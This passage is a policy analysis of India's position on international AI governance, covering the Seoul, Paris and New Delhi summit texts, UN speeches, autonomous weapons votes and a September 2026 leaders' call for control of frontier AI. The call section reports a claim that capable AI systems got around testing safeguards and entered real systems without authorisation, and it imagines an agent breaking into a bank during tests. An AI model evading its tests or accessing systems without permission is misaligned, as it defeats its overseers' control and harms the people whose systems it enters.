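Ten countries and the EU, but not India, adopted a declaration at a small leaders' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, and the EU agreed on a longer statement. They said they would work to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. One example was a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Sixteen companies, none of them Indian, also made voluntary safety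 commitments.

The ministers' statement was also voluntary, but in it India endorsed the search for capability thresholds. An objection to thresholds in principle is therefore a less likely explanation of India's later behaviour, and its diplomats would find it hard to argue for one. They could still object to how other countries set thresholds.

Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with French President Emmanuel Macron. He told delegates that the world needed to work together on governance and standards, and that governance also meant promoting innovation and giving the Global South access to AI. India and about sixty other signatories, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which again imposed no legal duties. Britain refused to sign, complaining that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security. The United States did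 not sign either, warning that regulation could hold back innovation, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today.

India was thus willing to sign a text that Washington disliked. The text required nothing of Indian companies, so signing it is only slight evidence against the view that India's restraint in regulating AI at home means it will resist international rules.

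### The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India had more influence over the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi than over any earlier summit text, because it was the only host. Free Malaysia Today reported that 86 countries signed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. It listed several voluntary initiatives instead.

The signatories said that "deepening our understanding" of security issues remained important. They recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation, all three of which are also in the 2025 guidelines. They also covered workers' skills and energy-efficient AI, but did not commit any government to test a model or report an incident.

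The Indian government had planned to release the declaration on 20 February but held it back for a day to gather more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number," Vaishnaw told reporters, according to The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to ‘maximise’ signatories*. He already had more than 70 signatures and hoped to pass 80. He declined to say what the text contained.

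The United States signed this time, even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said on the day the declaration was due, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A declaration his government could still sign can't have demanded much. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, made the same argument to AFP, calling the text "another round of generic voluntary promises" and saying that American support showed it was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, however, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said that countries should turn them into binding law.

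The weak text is only partial evidence of what India wanted. A text that 86 countries accept will usually be weaker than the one its host would have written alone, and India could not have kept US support for a strong one. But the government chose to aim for the largest number of signatures. It could have proposed mandatory incident reporting, for example, which would have placed little burden on Indian developers, though the United States would probably have refused to sign, and perhaps other countries too.

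The drafts are not public, and Indian officials may have proposed stronger terms and then dropped them. But India put breadth first when it had the choice.

India also had commercial reasons not to annoy American companies. The Straits Times reported that the government expected more than $200 billion of AI investment over two years, and that American technology companies announced several deals and infrastructure projects in India that week. These commercial reasons play little part in any of the three views. A government might believe that strict rules on foreign developers would suit its banks and hospitals, yet avoid proposing them while those developers were deciding where to build data centres.

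That week India also signed a bilateral declaration with the United States, in which the two governments promised a global approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". This is more revealing than the main declaration, because India had to satisfy only one other government and the promise concerns international policy rather than Indian law. It is probably the best evidence in India's diplomatic record that its light regulation at home implies opposition to binding international rules. But the promise only describes an attitude, and a government could require tests of a few very capable models and still call itself friendly to entrepreneurs.

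India turned to Washington again in June 2026, after the United States restricted two Anthropic models. New Delhi said the United States had pledged that India's access to AI would continue (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). India therefore addressed one of its main worries about frontier models through a bilateral assurance. A later American president could drop that assurance more easily than a treaty obligation, so a treaty could offer more protection, but only if the United States joined it.

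### India's statements at the United Nations

Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, spoke for India at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026. He promoted India's own approach and said that AI governance should preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that countries in the Global South could not take part meaningfully until they had closed "glaring capacity gaps".

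Singh was more ambitious about the UN's role than India's domestic policy suggests. He said the dialogue had to take place at the UN, and described it as "not merely a forum but a deciding forum". He also said governments should choose consensus over conflict and not let technology outrun diplomacy. A government that wanted minimal international regulation would have had no reason to ask for a deciding forum.

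However, he did not say what the forum should decide. He also spoke of consensus, and any government can block a decision that requires consensus. India would therefore have a seat and, in effect, a veto. His speech fits the view that India resists outside control rather than regulation, but it does not show that India would accept a decision it disliked.

Singh's superior, external affairs minister S. Jaishankar, sounded less enthusiastic about international institutions that September. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* reported that, speaking on the 22nd about cooperation among developing countries, he complained that organisations from which India had expected solutions had "instead become a problem for us to solve". He said AI must not create new divides, and asked developing countries to use their existing platforms to keep their concerns from losing priority. He also wanted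 them to share AI tools they had developed themselves.

Four days later he addressed the General Assembly. NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem* quotes the main passage, in which he defended "the right of each nation" to shape its AI ecosystem. He said countries should develop their own models and deploy them in ways consistent with their national goals. He also warned that misuse of AI was worsening bias and weakening mutual respect, but he made no proposal for frontier models.

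Some frontier rules would conflict with this right more than others. A cap on training compute would clearly limit a country's right to develop its own models, and an international licence would limit how it could deploy them. A duty to report incidents would limit neither, and pre-release testing would conflict with the right only if a foreign body could fail an Indian model. Jaishankar's principle is therefore a fairly good guide to which rules India would resist, but it does not rule out all of them.

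The news agency IANS took Jaishankar to mean that countries should not have to follow a single path, and described national choice as "at the heart of India's approach" (*Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, published by Prokerala, 2026). This is the agency's summary, not a quotation from him, but it seems fair. Jaishankar also told the assembly that "the post-1945 order is giving way to new realities", and a government that believes this will expect more influence over new institutions than it had over the old ones.

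IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* reports that other leaders asked for different things in the same debate. The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, wanted countries to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models. Malaysia's minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said the Global South could not simply become "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, worried about dependence on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere", but also said that national laws could not regulate a technology that crosses every border.

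Briceño's speech shows that a country can resent rules written by others and still want international ones. Jaishankar expressed that resentment much more clearly than any wish for common rules.

### The call for control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, just before these speeches, Finland and Norway launched the most specific appeal yet from heads of government for oversight of frontier AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which lists the signatories, the leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without authorisation. They wanted AI to stay "under human direction, oversight and control", and made three requests.

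- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

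The first request is slightly odd, because a company cannot make a test legally mandatory for itself. The leaders presumably expected governments to mandate it, but they did not say so.

In the Kerala cooperative bank example, the American developer would test its model before deployment and let an outside evaluator examine it. If an agent broke into the bank during the tests, governments would share the report, so CERT-In would hear about it. If the model's hacking ability crossed an agreed threshold, the new institution would call a meeting of governments. It could not order the developer to withhold the model, because the leaders did not ask for that power.

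Signing would therefore have committed India to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding. The call does not create a UN agency or specify the thresholds, and governments would still have to negotiate both.

Twenty-two people signed, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Besides European leaders, the signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained on Facebook that he signed because AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.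 The newspaper called Singapore the only Asian signatory, overlooking Kazakhstan and the Gulf states. Nobody signed from South Asia, or from East Asia other than Singapore.

India is not on the list. The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, by a defence and technology policy adviser, describes the absence of the United States and China as telling and adds, "nor did India". The column reports no explanation from the Indian government, which does not appear to have given one publicly. Jaishankar's speeches on 22 and 26 September would have been natural occasions to do so, but press reports of them contain no comment on the call.

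The missing signature does not show that India refused. Indian officials may have disliked the idea of a new institution or of endorsing a text that Finland and Norway had launched. They may have wanted to wait for the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping later that week, or the request may have been delayed between ministries. Other leaders can also still endorse the call.

The other absentees support this caution. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian news report, names Britain, France, Japan and South Korea among them. Britain, South Korea, France and India had hosted the four global AI summits, and none of them signed. France already applies the EU's AI Act, which is much stricter than anything in the call, so opposition to all regulation of frontier models can hardly explain its absence.

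The call also met three of India's demands, which Singh had set out: human oversight, action on capacity gaps and discussion at the UN. It did not propose any limit on which models a country may build, so India could have signed it without contradicting Jaishankar. South Africa and Kenya evidently saw no conflict between the call and the interests of developing countries.

The columnist argued that India should join any open framework but make its support for oversight depend on fair access to computing power and models. He also said India should strengthen its AI Safety Institute so that Indian evaluators help design the tests, and seek a seat in any system for reporting incidents, because harm that starts elsewhere will reach Indian markets. There is no sign yet that the government has adopted this advice.

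### Autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have discussed a binding rule on one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many countries want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. India is a party to the convention, and an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired its expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. The group works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

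In 2023 Austria and other supporters of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Its disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted on 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. India voted against, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, while China and Israel abstained.

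The resolution stressed the urgent need to address the challenges raised by these weapons, and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, companies, scientists and civil society in a report. It would not have banned anything, so India was opposing an early step that could lead to a binding rule rather than the rule itself.

Indian diplomats have given two main reasons for their position on autonomous weapons. They say the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the right forum because it includes the main military powers and balances military needs against humanitarian ones. They also consider a binding treaty premature while countries still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Russia made a similar argument about the forum when it explained its vote, saying the resolution would undermine the work of the expert group.

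The argument about the forum supports the view that India resists outside control, because India has a veto in the expert group but only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. The argument about timing supports the view that a government reluctant to regulate AI at home will also resist international rules, because Vaishnaw and Krishnan make much the same complaint about AI laws in Europe. The vote alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

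India's position has also shifted. When the General Assembly returned to the subject in 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, so India had at least stopped opposing the process.

India's votes on space security in the same year lend some support to the argument about the forum. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* shows that India abstained on a resolution promoting norms of responsible behaviour in space, which 166 countries supported. It neither opposed nor abstained on another resolution, which set up a consensus-based group to make recommendations on preventing an arms race in space. Two votes are limited evidence, and neither concerned AI, but they are what one would expect from a government that wants to keep a veto.

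India has not opposed every UN text on military AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal talks on AI in the military domain. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that opposed or abstained, and India is not among them, so it voted in favour unless it was absent. India was also not among the nine countries, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States, that opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

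India's position on autonomous weapons is an imperfect guide to its position on frontier models. A weapons treaty would bind India's own armed forces, which face two nuclear-armed neighbours, whereas a frontier rule would at first apply mainly to foreign companies. But if a frontier treaty covered military models, Indian diplomats would probably repeat their objections from 2023.

### How the three views fare

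The table compares these events with what one would expect under each view. The entries are judgments, and "fits" means only that the event is unsurprising under that view.

| Event | Restraint at home means resistance abroad | India resists outside control, not regulation | Frontier rules would mainly bind other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, 2023–25 | Fits: no legal duties | Fits: no outside body gained power | Fits: Indian developers gave up nothing |
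| Vote against the autonomous weapons resolution, 2023 | Fits: India called a treaty premature | Fits well: India preferred a forum where it has a veto | Not a test: a treaty would bind India's own forces |
| Talks on military AI, 2025 | Fits: only talks | Fits: only talks | Not a test |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Fits well: voluntary measures | Fits: each country decides for itself | Fits poorly: no duties for foreign developers |
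| Declaration with the United States, February 2026 | Fits well: promises a global approach friendly to innovation | Fits: no outside body | Fits poorly: favours the companies that a frontier rule would bind |
| Singh's speech in Geneva, July 2026 | Fits poorly: he wanted a "deciding forum" | Fits well: UN, by consensus | Fits: India could gain from common rules |
| Jaishankar's General Assembly speech, September 2026 | Fits: he proposed no duties | Fits well: he defended national choice | Fits poorly: he defended countries' right to build their own models |
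| No signature on the September 2026 call | Fits if India objected to oversight | Fits if India objected to who would control it | Fits poorly if India stayed out on purpose |

The four declarations from 2023 to 2025 and the 2025 vote for talks fit all three views, so they are not evidence for any one view over the others.

Singh's speech is the best evidence for deciding between the first two views, because a government that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would not have asked for a forum with the power to make decisions. The declaration with the United States, however, suggests that India does mainly want to avoid regulation. India gave up little by making either statement.

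India's record is hardest to reconcile with the view that frontier rules would mainly bind other countries. If the government saw strict rules on foreign developers as a way to protect Indian users with little burden on India, it could have proposed some in New Delhi or supported the call in September. As far as public sources show, it did neither. The rules may still mainly bind other countries. Indian officials may know that a frontier rule would benefit Indian banks and hospitals, but think American investment and access to American models matter more.

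The view that India resists outside control fits the record a little better than the other two. It explains the vote on autonomous weapons, Singh's preference for consensus and Jaishankar's insistence on national choice. However, this view hasn't faced a hard test, because no summit has offered India a strict rule with a real say in how it works. The record therefore doesn't show whether India would accept a strict rule on those terms.

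India has not yet had to vote on a binding treaty on frontier AI. None of the summit texts was a binding treaty, and the leaders who signed the September call asked UN members only to explore an institution. A treaty may take years. The columnist in The Indian Express recalled that UN experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on eleven voluntary norms. The UN now has a permanent body on the subject, but its norms are still not binding.

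An earlier test is more likely, such as a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations on the institution. India would have to choose between supporting a process in which it has one vote and asking, as it did with autonomous weapons, for a forum that works by consensus.
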